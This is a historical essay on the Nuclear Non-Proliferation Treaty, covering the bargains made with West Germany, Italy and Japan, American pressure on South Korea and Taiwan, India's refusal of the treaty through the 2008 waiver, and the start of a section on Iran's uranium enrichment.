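The United States and the Soviet Union proposed separate draft treaties in 1965. Both drafts barred nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to other states, but they differed on alliances. Washington still wanted room for a shared NATO nuclear force, while Moscow wanted to close every route by which West Germany might gain a say over nuclear weapons. Western leaders also worried about a German bomb, as the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* points out, so the two governments were arguing mainly about how much nuclear sharing NATO could keep.

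By autumn 1966 the United States had lost interest in the shared force, and its secret talks with the Soviet Union produced the formula behind Articles I and II. The ban on transfers does not mention the American bombs already stored in West Germany under American control. Alberque (2017), answering Russian complaints that NATO's arrangements break the treaty, argues that the two governments wrote the text together so that those arrangements would remain legal.

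The American record supports him. In April 1967 Washington gave Soviet negotiators its own interpretation of the two articles. Under that interpretation, the treaty would not affect American weapons on allied soil or NATO's nuclear planning, and a future united European state could inherit the British or French arsenal. The Soviet delegate made no comment. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, later assured a German politician that there would be no treaty if Moscow rejected the interpretation. Moscow neither rejected nor endorsed it.

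Other governments had less influence on the text, but the United States and the Soviet Union needed their votes. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018) traces the disarmament clause to the fear among states without nuclear weapons "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Both superpowers supported Mexican proposals on disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy to win those states over. Sweden obtained a provision for further review conferences. The superpowers submitted a joint draft on 11 March 1968.

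Washington wanted governments to sign before August, when the non-nuclear states planned a conference of their own and might make demands that neither superpower would accept. An American count in April found 22 governments in favour and 26 probably in favour, together fewer than half of the UN's 124 members. American diplomats asked doubtful governments at least not to obstruct the treaty. Brazil disliked the prospect of a 25-year technological freeze, but its foreign minister told Rusk that he would neither campaign against the treaty nor propose amendments. According to the UN General Assembly committee record, sponsors added a passage to the resolution saying that signatories would be able to acquire nuclear materials and equipment for peaceful use.

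The General Assembly approved the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). Brazil, Argentina, France and India abstained. The junior states were less content than the vote suggests. Kumar cites William Epstein, who followed the negotiations closely, as saying that most of the 95 thought the treaty unbalanced but better than nothing. Epstein also quoted an American official who called it the "biggest con game of modern times". West Germany, the state the treaty most concerned, had no vote because it was not yet a UN member.

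### West Germany's objections

Franz Josef Strauss, West Germany's finance minister, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic proportions", referring to the 1919 peace treaty that disarmed Germany. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. In February 1967 Strauss wrote to Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger that the government could not sign the treaty while he remained a minister. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat's report that among the 50 or 60 leading politicians and officials "there is not one who supports the NPT".

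Few of these people were asking for a German bomb. Adenauer had promised in 1954, as part of the agreements that brought West Germany into NATO, not to make nuclear weapons on German soil. The closest the country came to a bomb afterwards was a plan in 1957 and 1958 for joint work with France and Italy, which de Gaulle stopped. In 1969 the defence minister, Gerhard Schröder, told his American counterpart that a national nuclear force was not an issue. He had good reason to reassure an ally, but his statement is consistent with the rest of the record.

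The NPT would extend this promise from allies to the Soviet Union. Strauss passed on a note, supposedly from French friends, warning that Moscow could exploit the vague wording of Articles I and II to push West Germany towards neutrality. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's disarmament commissioner, confirmed that the vagueness reflected "a quite conscious dissent" between Washington and Moscow.

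Inspection caused the longest dispute. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, legally owned the civil nuclear material of its six members (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) and already inspected their plants. In September 1967 the Soviet Union proposed IAEA safeguards in terms that did not clearly recognise this system. West Germany feared that Euratom's inspections would collapse, leaving France, which was not going to sign the treaty, free from any controls. Italian officials expected investors to move their nuclear projects to France.

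Soviet negotiators dismissed Euratom's system as "self-inspection". The compromise they accepted in January 1968 lets states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or together with other states. Both sides understood that this allowed Euratom to negotiate for its members, though the text does not name it. Euratom would keep its inspectors, and the IAEA would verify their work by doing more than checking paperwork but less than a full second inspection.

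The United States and Britain also offered to open their own plants to inspection. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson promised to accept IAEA safeguards on all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Canada had already told its allies that it would drop its objection to unequal inspection if the two countries made such offers. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, called the American offer "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". The Soviet Union refused any inspection of its own plants.

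The third change limited the treaty's duration. The first joint text, in August 1967, had no time limit. The draft of January 1968 set a term of 25 years, and Kiesinger thanked Johnson for the American change of position. The U.S. Department of State history quotes an internal argument that the allies' difficulties arose mainly from the indefinite application of Articles I and II and much less from inspection. The officials making this argument were resisting a proposal to drop compulsory inspection, so they had a reason to play down complaints about it. But the allies did press hard for a limited term.

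### The alliance and the Soviet Union

West Germany relied on American protection, but from 1969 the United States, like any NATO member, could leave the alliance on a year's notice. The NPT would bind West Germany for 25 years. In February 1968 the senior diplomat Georg Duckwitz therefore asked for a "solemn declaration" by the US president that American nuclear and conventional forces would stay ready to defend Europe as long as the allies needed and wanted them.

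Washington offered to strongly reaffirm the North Atlantic Treaty and told the West Germans that a fundamental change in NATO's guarantee would justify leaving the NPT. Bonn replied that this did not go far enough. Even so, the American offer was much firmer than what the NPT's sponsors offered to states outside alliances. In its instructions on the Security Council resolution that accompanied the NPT, Washington said the resolution would create "no new security commitments for nuclear-weapon states".

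Soviet troops crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia in August 1968, which hardened German opposition to the treaty. Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany never signed. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, answered that the treaty's failure would benefit the alliance. If the missing German signature caused that failure, he expected West Germany to face a severe test that it could survive. Schnippenkötter thought the practical consequences would be small. Both men opposed the treaty, and others in the Foreign Office disagreed with them, but their advice suggests that refusal looked possible. Many in Bonn still thought the country had no real choice, because nearly every other European government wanted it to join.

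Kiesinger put off the decision on whether to sign the NPT until after the election of September 1969. Brandt then became chancellor and signed on 28 November, adding a declaration and a note that set out German conditions. He had argued a year earlier that his policy of détente, or easing relations with the communist states, would not be credible unless West Germany signed. The Soviet Union had already offered to drop its demand for a separate German renunciation of nuclear weapons if Bonn joined the treaty. A Soviet-German treaty followed in 1970, and West Germany entered the United Nations in 1973. Part of what West Germany received for accepting the NPT therefore came from the Soviet Union, the rival it feared.

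Signing did not yet bind West Germany to the treaty's terms. The United States had advised the Euratom members to sign and, if necessary, delay ratification until Euratom and the IAEA had an agreement, rather than attach formal reservations, which it thought would encourage other states to make their own. The two organisations signed their agreement in April 1973, and the German parliament voted for ratification in February 1974. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg all completed ratification on 2 May 1975, three days before the first review conference. For more than five years, West Germany had the diplomatic benefit of its signature while keeping some control over how inspection would work.

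Washington could have used nuclear fuel to hurry the Europeans, since it had agreed to supply Euratom until 1995. In 1968 officials wanted to state in a letter about future supplies that the United States expected an inspection agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, objected that an implied threat would make the Europeans less likely to accept the treaty. Rusk left the statement out.

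West Germany also kept a sensitive technology, uranium enrichment. In March 1970 it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to develop centrifuges and build enrichment plants together, which the NPT did not prohibit.

### Italy's search for a middle rank

Italy shared most of West Germany's objections. In January 1968 it also proposed that the treaty take effect only after the ten states with the largest nuclear power capacity had ratified it, and that any amendment require the approval of the same ten. This would have created a middle tier, including Italy, between the nuclear-weapon states and everyone else.

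Washington refused, reckoning that the rule would give a veto to states including West Germany, Italy, India, Japan, Israel and South Africa, and that some of them might never agree to a treaty. The Italians dropped the idea and asked instead for automatic review conferences, guaranteed fuel supplies and an easier exit, but got none of these in the form they wanted. In April the American embassy in Rome reported that Italy still viewed the treaty like "a dose of castor oil". Italy signed in January 1969 anyway. It had the same alliance guarantee and Euratom inspectors as West Germany.

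### Japan's guarantee and its industry

China's first nuclear test in October 1964 worried Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato. That December he told the American ambassador that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others had them. In January 1965 he asked President Johnson whether the United States would answer a nuclear attack on Japan, and Johnson said it would. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Japanese public strongly opposed a bomb. In 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto its territory.

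By the time the treaty was in draft, Japanese officials were mostly defending their civil industry. They told an American team in November 1967 that they did not intend to have nuclear weapons, but that any obstruction of Japanese research would be unbearable. Companies feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. Officials had also noticed that the Euratom countries were reluctant to let in the IAEA, whose safeguards Japan already accepted.

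The Americans replied that their own companies had found IAEA inspection satisfactory, and that the treaty allowed research on enriching uranium. But they would not share information about their gaseous-diffusion plants, which enriched uranium for weapons. In March 1968 Japan asked for a definition of the "other nuclear explosive devices" that the treaty banned. Washington defined them as devices that release a large amount of nuclear energy in microseconds from a very compact source. This definition left Japan free to develop every kind of reactor it had asked about.

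Japan signed the treaty in February 1970 and said that its inspection terms must be no worse than those of other parties, meaning mainly Euratom. In August 1975 President Ford publicly confirmed that the American commitment to defend Japan covered nuclear as well as conventional attack, and Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976. Its safeguards agreement, signed in March 1977, gave Japan's national inspectors a role similar to that of Euratom's inspectors.

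That year the two governments also quarrelled over a plutonium-separation plant at Tokai. President Carter wanted to discourage such plants everywhere, but Japan insisted, and in September 1977 Washington agreed that the plant could start work. Japan had given up the weapon but kept much of the industry it would need to build one. Near the end of the treaty negotiations, American officials had warned that states could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

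### Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, 1 July 1968. Both later worked secretly towards a bomb, and the United States stopped them largely with threats.

President Park Chung-hee began the South Korean programme after President Nixon decided in 1970 to withdraw one of the two American divisions in the country. The programme relied on the plutonium plant that France had agreed to sell. India's nuclear test in May 1974 made American officials look harder at such purchases. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 but did not give up the plant. That year the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned Korean officials that they could lose American loans, reactor technology and the security partnership if they went ahead with it. Seoul cancelled the French contract in January 1976. In May Donald Rumsfeld, the defence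 secretary, told his Korean counterpart that Washington would review the entire relationship if South Korea sought nuclear weapons.

The threat was strong because about 40,000 American troops were still helping to deter North Korea, and no other country could replace them. In 1977 Carter weakened it by announcing that he would withdraw the American ground troops anyway. He suspended the plan in 1979. Some weapons research seems to have continued until Park's assassination later that year.

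Taiwan ratified the NPT in January 1970 and lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing the next year. It had a Canadian research reactor suited to making plutonium, and by 1976 American officials suspected its scientists were preparing to separate the plutonium. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised Washington in September 1976 that Taiwan would not do so. The Americans did not trust the promise, and in 1977 they made Taiwan shut down the reactor for a time and accept tighter limits on its research. They mainly threatened to end cooperation on nuclear power, but Taiwan's leaders knew they also depended on American protection against China. Washington ended its defence treaty with Taiwan when it recognised Beijing in 1979. Taiwan later resumed some of the work, and in 1988 a senior scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States with evidence of it. Washington then had the reactor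 closed for good.

South Korea and Taiwan are poor evidence that states willingly accept junior status for a guarantee. Both had the guarantee, doubted that it would last, and gave up their weapons programs only when they faced losing still more. American pressure also had unequal results among the junior states, since Japan kept its plutonium plant while South Korea lost the one it had ordered.

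### Which promises lasted

When the treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, the United States and its allies wanted to extend it indefinitely, while several non-aligned states preferred further fixed periods that would let them bargain again. A majority favoured indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote as part of a package. The nuclear-weapon states promised to conclude a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996 and to pursue disarmament with determination. The package also called for talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, and for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

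Governments finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force. They have not negotiated an agreement on weapons material, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. Meanwhile, the junior states could no longer refuse to renew the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Germany needed that option less than West Germany once had, because it had renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that settled its reunification.

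The treaty still includes the right to withdraw, though only North Korea has tried to use it. Britain and the United States kept their promise to accept inspections, and their agreements with the IAEA took effect in 1978 and 1980. But the agency has chosen to inspect few of the plants on their lists, because inspectors learn little by checking for diversion in a state that may legally have nuclear weapons. The offers eased the complaint about unequal status and some of the commercial worry, but they did not make the burden of inspection equal.

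The disarmament promise has the worst record. The junior states wanted review conferences partly to enforce it, but no conference since 2010 has agreed on a final document, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). On 22 May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward for adoption. The Arms Control Association reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants.

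Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. On that view, the failures are weak evidence of whether the junior states still accept their place. But the 2026 draft grew weaker on disarmament before it failed. Geo News reports that negotiators removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found lasting disagreement over disarmament, peaceful uses and non-proliferation. Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", although the parties still declared general support for the treaty.

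## India's rejection of the treaty and its later terms, 1964 to 2008

West Germany and Japan were American allies when they joined the NPT. India had no ally when China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, tested a bomb in October 1964. For the next three years Indian governments looked for a promise of protection that would not draw India into either Cold War bloc. They did not find one, and India refused the treaty in 1968.

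### Protection for a non-aligned state

India was closer to a bomb than most other states without one. According to *India and the NPT* (Weiss 2010), Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, told Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru in 1960 that he could make a bomb in about a year. Nehru told him to wait for his approval. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States had sold it the heavy water needed to run the reactor. Both had required a promise of peaceful use but not inspections. Bhabha had also helped defeat an American proposal in 1956 to let the IAEA limit how much plutonium each country could keep.

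After China's test, Bhabha argued on the radio for an Indian deterrent, and the nationalist Jana Sangh party proposed a motion in parliament supporting a bomb, which failed. Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed nuclear weapons but accepted a compromise from Bhabha and allowed work towards a "peaceful" nuclear explosive. In November 1964 K. R. Narayanan, a foreign ministry official, argued in *India and the Chinese Bomb* that an Indian bomb would be justified. Joshi (2017) found in *Waiting for the Bomb*, a study of Indian government papers, that Narayanan's superiors did not adopt the idea.

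Cost was one reason for India to hesitate over building a bomb. Bhabha thought that India could have a reasonable capability for $20 million. His colleague Homi Sethna was much more pessimistic, according to an American memo of 1966. Sethna thought that a few bombs would be worse than none because they would invite a Chinese attack, and that a credible deterrent would require 150. India was then short of food and foreign currency, and relied on Western aid for both.

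The alternative was for another country to deter China. Within days of the Chinese test, President Johnson promised states without nuclear weapons "strong support against some threat of nuclear blackmail". The American ambassador in Delhi, Chester Bowles, had already suggested a quiet understanding that would protect India much as the United States protected Japan. But in November India's ambassador in Washington, B. K. Nehru, said that non-alignment ruled out a firm defence agreement, so the offer could not become formal. Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001) traces these exchanges through American records. According to *Memorandum from McKeown to Plimsoll*, an Indian official named Jain told Australian diplomats much the same as Nehru.

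Non-alignment had not stopped India from asking for help in an emergency. As Chinese troops advanced in November 1962, Nehru asked President Kennedy for twelve squadrons of fighters and two of bombers, and an American aircraft carrier was on its way when the fighting ended. But Indian governments would not promise loyalty in advance. An American guarantee alone would also have put their good relations with Moscow at risk, so India asked for one from both superpowers.

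### Jha's mission

In April 1967 Indira Gandhi, prime minister since the previous year, sent her secretary, L. K. Jha, to Moscow, Paris, Washington and London. In a top-secret note, Jha (1967), *Nuclear Security*, he reported telling the State Department what India needed from a security guarantee. It had to cover nuclear blackmail as well as attack, and it had to come from at least the United States and the Soviet Union. The guarantors would have to move as soon as a threat began to develop and, if an attack came, act at once and go to the Security Council afterwards. They would have to do so whatever the merits of the underlying quarrel.

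Moscow had already sent India a draft declaration. After India objected, Moscow sent a second, which accepted that action should start when a threat was developing, without waiting for the Security Council. But Jha thought the new text was weak because it said only that the nuclear-armed permanent members "will have to act immediately" and did not commit the Soviet Union itself. Unlike the first draft, it also mentioned the NPT.

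Jha tried to combine the Soviet text with an American one and gave the Americans a draft in which the United States promised "prompt, effective and adequate action". Moscow rejected the draft without giving specific reasons. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, did not want to seek fresh Senate approval and preferred a commitment the United States had already made in the UN Charter. The American military chiefs opposed any joint guarantee with the Soviet Union.

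Jha concluded that neither power would accept a legal obligation beyond the Charter, because it could commit them to military action and spending without a clear limit. He also saw a problem with India's request for a general promise. If the only concern were a Chinese attack on India in the near future, he wrote, both powers would take the strongest possible action, "guarantee or no guarantee", but a promise to help any country at any time would have to be much vaguer. India wanted a general promise because a special one looked like an alliance.

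The two sides also disagreed about what India would give in return. In April an Indian official told the press that India could not sign the treaty without satisfactory protection against nuclear attack, as Dawn reported. But in May the government prepared an answer for parliament, Haksar (1967), *Draft Reply to Starred Question No. 341 on L.K. Jha*. According to its notes for the prime minister, India had not offered to sign in exchange for a guarantee and would have considerable difficulty signing anyway. In June the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Rusk that he wanted the guarantee tied to the treaty. In September the Indian deputy prime minister, Morarji Desai, told Rusk that he did not think much of such assurances.

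Sarkar (2014), in *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power*, argues that the Johnson administration prioritized stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but was unwilling to do what was needed to keep India from deciding to build a bomb.

### "Atomic apartheid"

India publicly objected to the treaty as unfair. When negotiations opened in 1965, its delegate, V. C. Trivedi, compared the nuclear powers to a drunken emperor who banned drinking. India and seven other non-aligned states wanted a treaty that placed obligations on nuclear and non-nuclear states alike, and the General Assembly endorsed that principle the same year.

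India complained that the treaty let the five recognised powers keep adding to their arsenals. Its diplomats called this "vertical proliferation", as distinct from the "horizontal" spread to new states, which the treaty banned. Vikram Sarabhai, who succeeded Bhabha as head of the atomic programme, told the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in April 1967 that India was reluctant to give up the option of a bomb unless disarmament came next. In June 1968 India told the General Assembly that the disarmament clause was an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

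India also objected to the treaty's inspection rules. When McNamara claimed in a meeting that the treaty discriminated only over peaceful explosions, Jha replied that the nuclear powers did not have to open their own peaceful plants to inspectors.

India objected most angrily to the ban on peaceful explosions. It wanted to be free to make its own devices, while the Americans proposed that it buy the service from a nuclear power. India's delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva called such arrangements "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly". India had campaigned at the UN against South African apartheid for twenty years, so the comparison to apartheid suggested that the treaty, too, sorted its members by something they could not change.

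Under the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state and India did not. Weiss thinks this probably settled India's position.

Indira Gandhi gave a different reason in private. According to an American cable quoted by Varadarajan (2008), Canada's envoy warned her that refusing to sign would have economic "repercussions". She replied that with China at her back and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines", she saw no alternative to keeping the option of making nuclear weapons.

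### The papers of April 1968

On 11 April 1968, two months before the General Assembly vote, M. A. Husain, who had represented India at the Geneva talks, wrote a secret note to Indira Gandhi on how to explain a refusal to sign the treaty. In the note, *NPT and Security Assurances*, Husain (1968) assumed that the government would probably still refuse, although the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and Canada were all pressing it to reconsider.

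He advised India not to canvass for support or propose amendments, because a state that asks for changes is expected to sign when it gets them. He also advised against leading the opposition, since that would offend the superpowers. He wanted no pointed reference to France, which might one day sell India nuclear technology outside the treaty.

Husain wanted India to mention the Chinese threat but not to overplay it. If China looked like India's main reason for refusing the treaty, the nuclear powers could remove that reason by offering more assurances. Talk of China would also frighten the Indian public and help those who wanted a bomb.

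Husain called India's complaint about vertical proliferation "purely tactical", since most governments understood that the treaty was meant to stop the spread of weapons to new states, and even its fiercest critics had not proposed an amendment on existing arsenals. He added that both superpowers had told India privately that they had to keep their lead over China for as long as China threatened India and others. The arsenals India condemned in public thus helped protect it. Husain also dismissed the distinction between peaceful and military explosions as "scientifically untenable".

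Husain took some objections seriously. He thought the proposed Security Council resolution on assurances covered only parties to the treaty, bound nobody and added nothing to the Charter. It left the three powers free to decide whether an attack had taken place and what to do about it. But he did not want India to vote against the resolution, in case the promise proved useful in a nuclear crisis with China.

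A committee of senior officials discussed the note a week later and, according to Kumar, kept vertical proliferation as a leading argument despite Husain's doubts. P. N. Haksar, who had replaced Jha as the prime minister's secretary, then combined the papers into instructions for India's delegation. Haksar (1968) began *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* by saying that India should judge the treaty "in terms of our own interests". He cited as a precedent the 1951 peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign because it was unequal.

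Haksar repeated the familiar objections about arsenals, peaceful uses and inspection, and added that China was hostile to India and would remain outside the treaty. He told the delegation not to mention Pakistan. If other states proposed stronger wording on disarmament, India should vote for it and then explain that it did not go far enough. It was "safe to predict," he wrote, that such proposals would fall short. He also told the delegation to abstain on the assurances resolution, and India did so when the Security Council voted in June, as it had on the treaty itself.

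But Haksar also denied that the refusal was simply a way of "keeping the so-called options open". He said that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone else, but that having them was "neither necessary nor desirable".

### Cover or conviction

Kumar reads these papers as proof that India used principle as cover for its interests. The government had made up its mind before the negotiations ended, planned to call every improvement inadequate, and wanted to let the treaty pass without trying to block it. He goes further on the guarantees, inferring from Husain's warning about China that India was keen to avoid any firm commitment because one would have limited its choices.

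The political scientist Andrew Kennedy, in *India's Nuclear Odyssey*, treats India's search for protection as serious and partly successful. In his account, India sought and received implicit support against China from both superpowers in the 1960s and 1970s, which made a bomb less urgent. Jha's remark that both superpowers would act against China "guarantee or no guarantee" fits this account well. So does India's August 1971 friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, which obliged each country to consult the other if anyone attacked or threatened either.

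Frontline doubts that the search was sincere, partly on the grounds that India never offered a text of its own. But according to Jha's note, he gave the Americans a draft, though only on a "purely personal basis", and the Indian embassy passed it to Moscow. He had also persuaded the Soviet government to strengthen its first version. These efforts suggest that the search was sincere.

The papers show that the government had decided not to sign on the terms available, and that officials chose their public arguments partly for effect. They are much weaker evidence of the government's reasons. Husain's job was to advise on presentation, and he wrote a year after Jha had come home without a guarantee. He may have expected that any further offer would also be weak, and that it would make the refusal harder to defend without making India safer. He also asked the atomic energy department to consider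 how the treaty might be improved in case India had to sign one day, which hardly suggests a settled plan for a bomb.

Haksar's paper needs similar care because he wrote it for approval by the prime minister and then the Cabinet. Kumar notes that he added the opening paragraphs to keep the decision consistent with earlier foreign policy, so they may record the government's official reasons and not its private ones. Joshi also doubts that Haksar wrote a paper that the researcher Vivek Prahladan attributed to him in 2016, which called for nuclear-powered submarines carrying missiles that could strike deep inside China. Joshi thinks it was probably an outsider's book manuscript that ended up among Haksar's documents. He finds that the government had not decided on a weapons programme by 1970, when its atomic energy department was arguing against a strategic nuclear force.

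The documents don't show whether India would have signed in return for a binding guarantee from both superpowers, because neither offered one. India was also never offered a treaty that limited all arsenals, and Husain's word "tactical" makes it doubtful that such a treaty was the government's real condition in 1968. Yet for many Indians the moral language was sincere. George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian bomb, considers the wish to stand morally above the nuclear powers the strongest force restraining India, according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Weapons*. He traces both this wish and the desire for status that pushed India toward the bomb to the colonial past.

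### The 1974 explosion and the supply controls

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Husain had told Indira Gandhi six years earlier that there was no distinction between peaceful and military explosions, and Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. India had broken no treaty, but Canada and many Americans thought it had broken its promise about the reactor and the heavy water that produced the plutonium.

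Foreign help had gone well beyond the reactor. Weiss reports that more than a thousand Indian scientists took part in American research projects between 1955 and 1974, and that an American company did design work on the plant that separated plutonium. Sethna later called the early cooperation agreement the "bedrock" of the programme. As in China's case, the countries that had helped cut off their aid too late to prevent a test.

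Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1975 the main exporters, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their guidelines in 1978. That year the US Congress barred nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear work. The ban applied to fuel for India's Tarapur power station, which American companies had built and which ran on American enriched uranium under a 1963 agreement. France took over the fuel supply in 1982. In 1992 the Suppliers Group required all its members to make full inspection a condition of new sales, so India could no longer get round the rule by finding another seller.

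India did not build an arsenal soon after its 1974 test, which is odd if it tested only out of fear of China. Sagan attributes the test to domestic politics, noting that Indira Gandhi decided on it with a small circle of scientists and advisers while her government was deeply unpopular. Kennedy's explanation also allows for the delay, because Soviet backing made an arsenal less urgent.

### From the test ban to the tests

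By the late 1980s Soviet support was fading, and Pakistan was close to a bomb. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, Indira's son and successor, proposed at the UN that the nuclear powers eliminate their weapons in stages by 2010, while states able to build them promised not to. His plan was the closest thing to a test of whether India would accept a limit that applied to everyone, but the nuclear powers ignored it. Kennedy dates India's undeclared arsenal to these years and attributes it to the loss of Soviet support and the failure of this diplomacy.

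India's refusal of the test-ban treaty in 1996 is harder to explain by inequality. Nehru had called for an end to testing in 1954, and India had signed the partial ban of 1963. The new treaty banned all nuclear explosions and set the same rule for every party. India's government objected that it had no link to a timetable for disarmament, and that the five recognised powers could maintain their weapons with data from about two thousand tests, while India had carried out one. India blocked the text in Geneva, but other states took it to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty could not take effect until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it, and Indian officials resented this as a way to force their signature.

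China had made a similar complaint about the 1963 test ban, with similar justification. But India now had weapons to protect, which makes its objection look less like a demand for equal rules. Fair's *Lessons from India's Nuclear Tests* describes how the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995 and the test-ban talks convinced India's nuclear scientists that testing would become more damaging politically and economically. In December 1995 American satellites detected test preparations at Pokhran, and the Clinton administration persuaded India to stop them.

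The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), successor to the Jana Sangh, took office in March 1998. On 11 May the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, announced three underground tests. IIAS's *The return of Dr Strangelove* quotes him likening them to "the experiment conducted in May 1974". India conducted two more tests on 13 May. Vajpayee wrote to Clinton that India faced a nuclear-armed China, which had attacked it in 1962, and a Pakistan that China had helped to arm. Thirty years earlier, Haksar had told his delegation to leave Pakistan out of its arguments and not to overplay China.

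Jaswant Singh, Vajpayee's adviser and later his foreign minister, made the longer argument in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that autumn. He argued that India's security required either universal disarmament or an equal right to security for all. The 1995 extension had made disarmament unlikely. If nuclear weapons kept the five powers safe, he asked, why should Indian ones be dangerous? He also pointed out that most of the world already lived under nuclear protection, with Africa and southern Asia the main exceptions, and argued that India had gained nothing from decades of restraint.

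Singh's essay ties status to security so closely that it does little to help separate the two motives. The timing of the tests is a better guide. The BJP had wanted a bomb since 1964, so its election explains why the tests came in 1998 and not a year earlier. But Congress governments had built the weapons and prepared to test them in 1995, so the BJP was not the only party that wanted them.

### The waiver of 2008

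Pakistan tested its own devices in late May 1998. The Security Council condemned both countries and urged them to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Japan imposed economic sanctions, but Washington had lifted most of its own by late 2001. By then American officials saw India as a useful counterweight to China.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade. India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent IAEA inspection. It would keep the other eight and all its military plants closed to inspectors. It did not have to sign the NPT or the test ban, or stop making plutonium for weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its rule requiring full inspection on 6 September 2008. Austria, Ireland and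 New Zealand had held out for tougher conditions but gave way after India repeated its voluntary promise not to test.

The terms resemble the 1967 offer by the United States and Britain to let inspectors into their civil plants, except that India may not withdraw its reactors from inspection at will. Many Indians still thought the terms gave India subordinate status. A 2006 American law provided for ending cooperation if India tested again, and critics remembered the American fuel cut-off at Tarapur. India had asked for and received American promises to help it build a fuel reserve against another cut-off. The communist parties saw the agreement as a step toward alignment with the United States and withdrew their support from the government, which survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by 275 to 256.

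### The price of refusal

Weiss writes that India "paid dearly", losing decades of nuclear trade, which slowed its power programme and hurt other high-technology industries. Nuclear plants still supplied less than 3 per cent of Indian electricity in 2008, partly because the country was short of uranium. The embargo was not the only cause, since poor management also held the programme back. Japan and West Germany, which signed the treaty, had built large nuclear industries by the 1980s, but they had American protection, which the treaty would not have given India.

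The tests did not clearly make India safer either. Pakistan's tests in response weakened the advantage of India's larger army, and the two countries fought in Kashmir a year later. APLN's *What Did India Gain by Getting the Bomb* (2020) argues that India would be better off in a world without nuclear weapons, including its own, but does not recommend that India disarm alone.

India regained access to the international market for nuclear fuel and reactors while keeping its weapons, an exemption no other state outside the treaty has had. Canada, which had cut India off in 1974, began sending it uranium in 2015. The 2008 waiver came 34 years after India's first nuclear explosion, and it owed as much to India's growing economy and American worry about China as to the bomb itself. The waiver did not change India's status under the NPT, and India's application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group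 has been stalled since 2016 because China insists that new members belong to the treaty.

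## Iran's claim to enrich uranium, 1970 to 2026

Unlike India, which stayed outside the NPT and built a bomb, Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and its government still says that it will never make nuclear weapons. But it refuses to permanently give up enriching uranium, a further limit that the treaty does not place on Japan, Germany or Brazil. As of December 2026, Iran had maintained that refusal through two decades of on-and-off sanctions and two wars.

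### Why reactor fuel is close to bomb material

In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas and feed the gas into a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins faster than sound. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the centre. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant links thousands of them.

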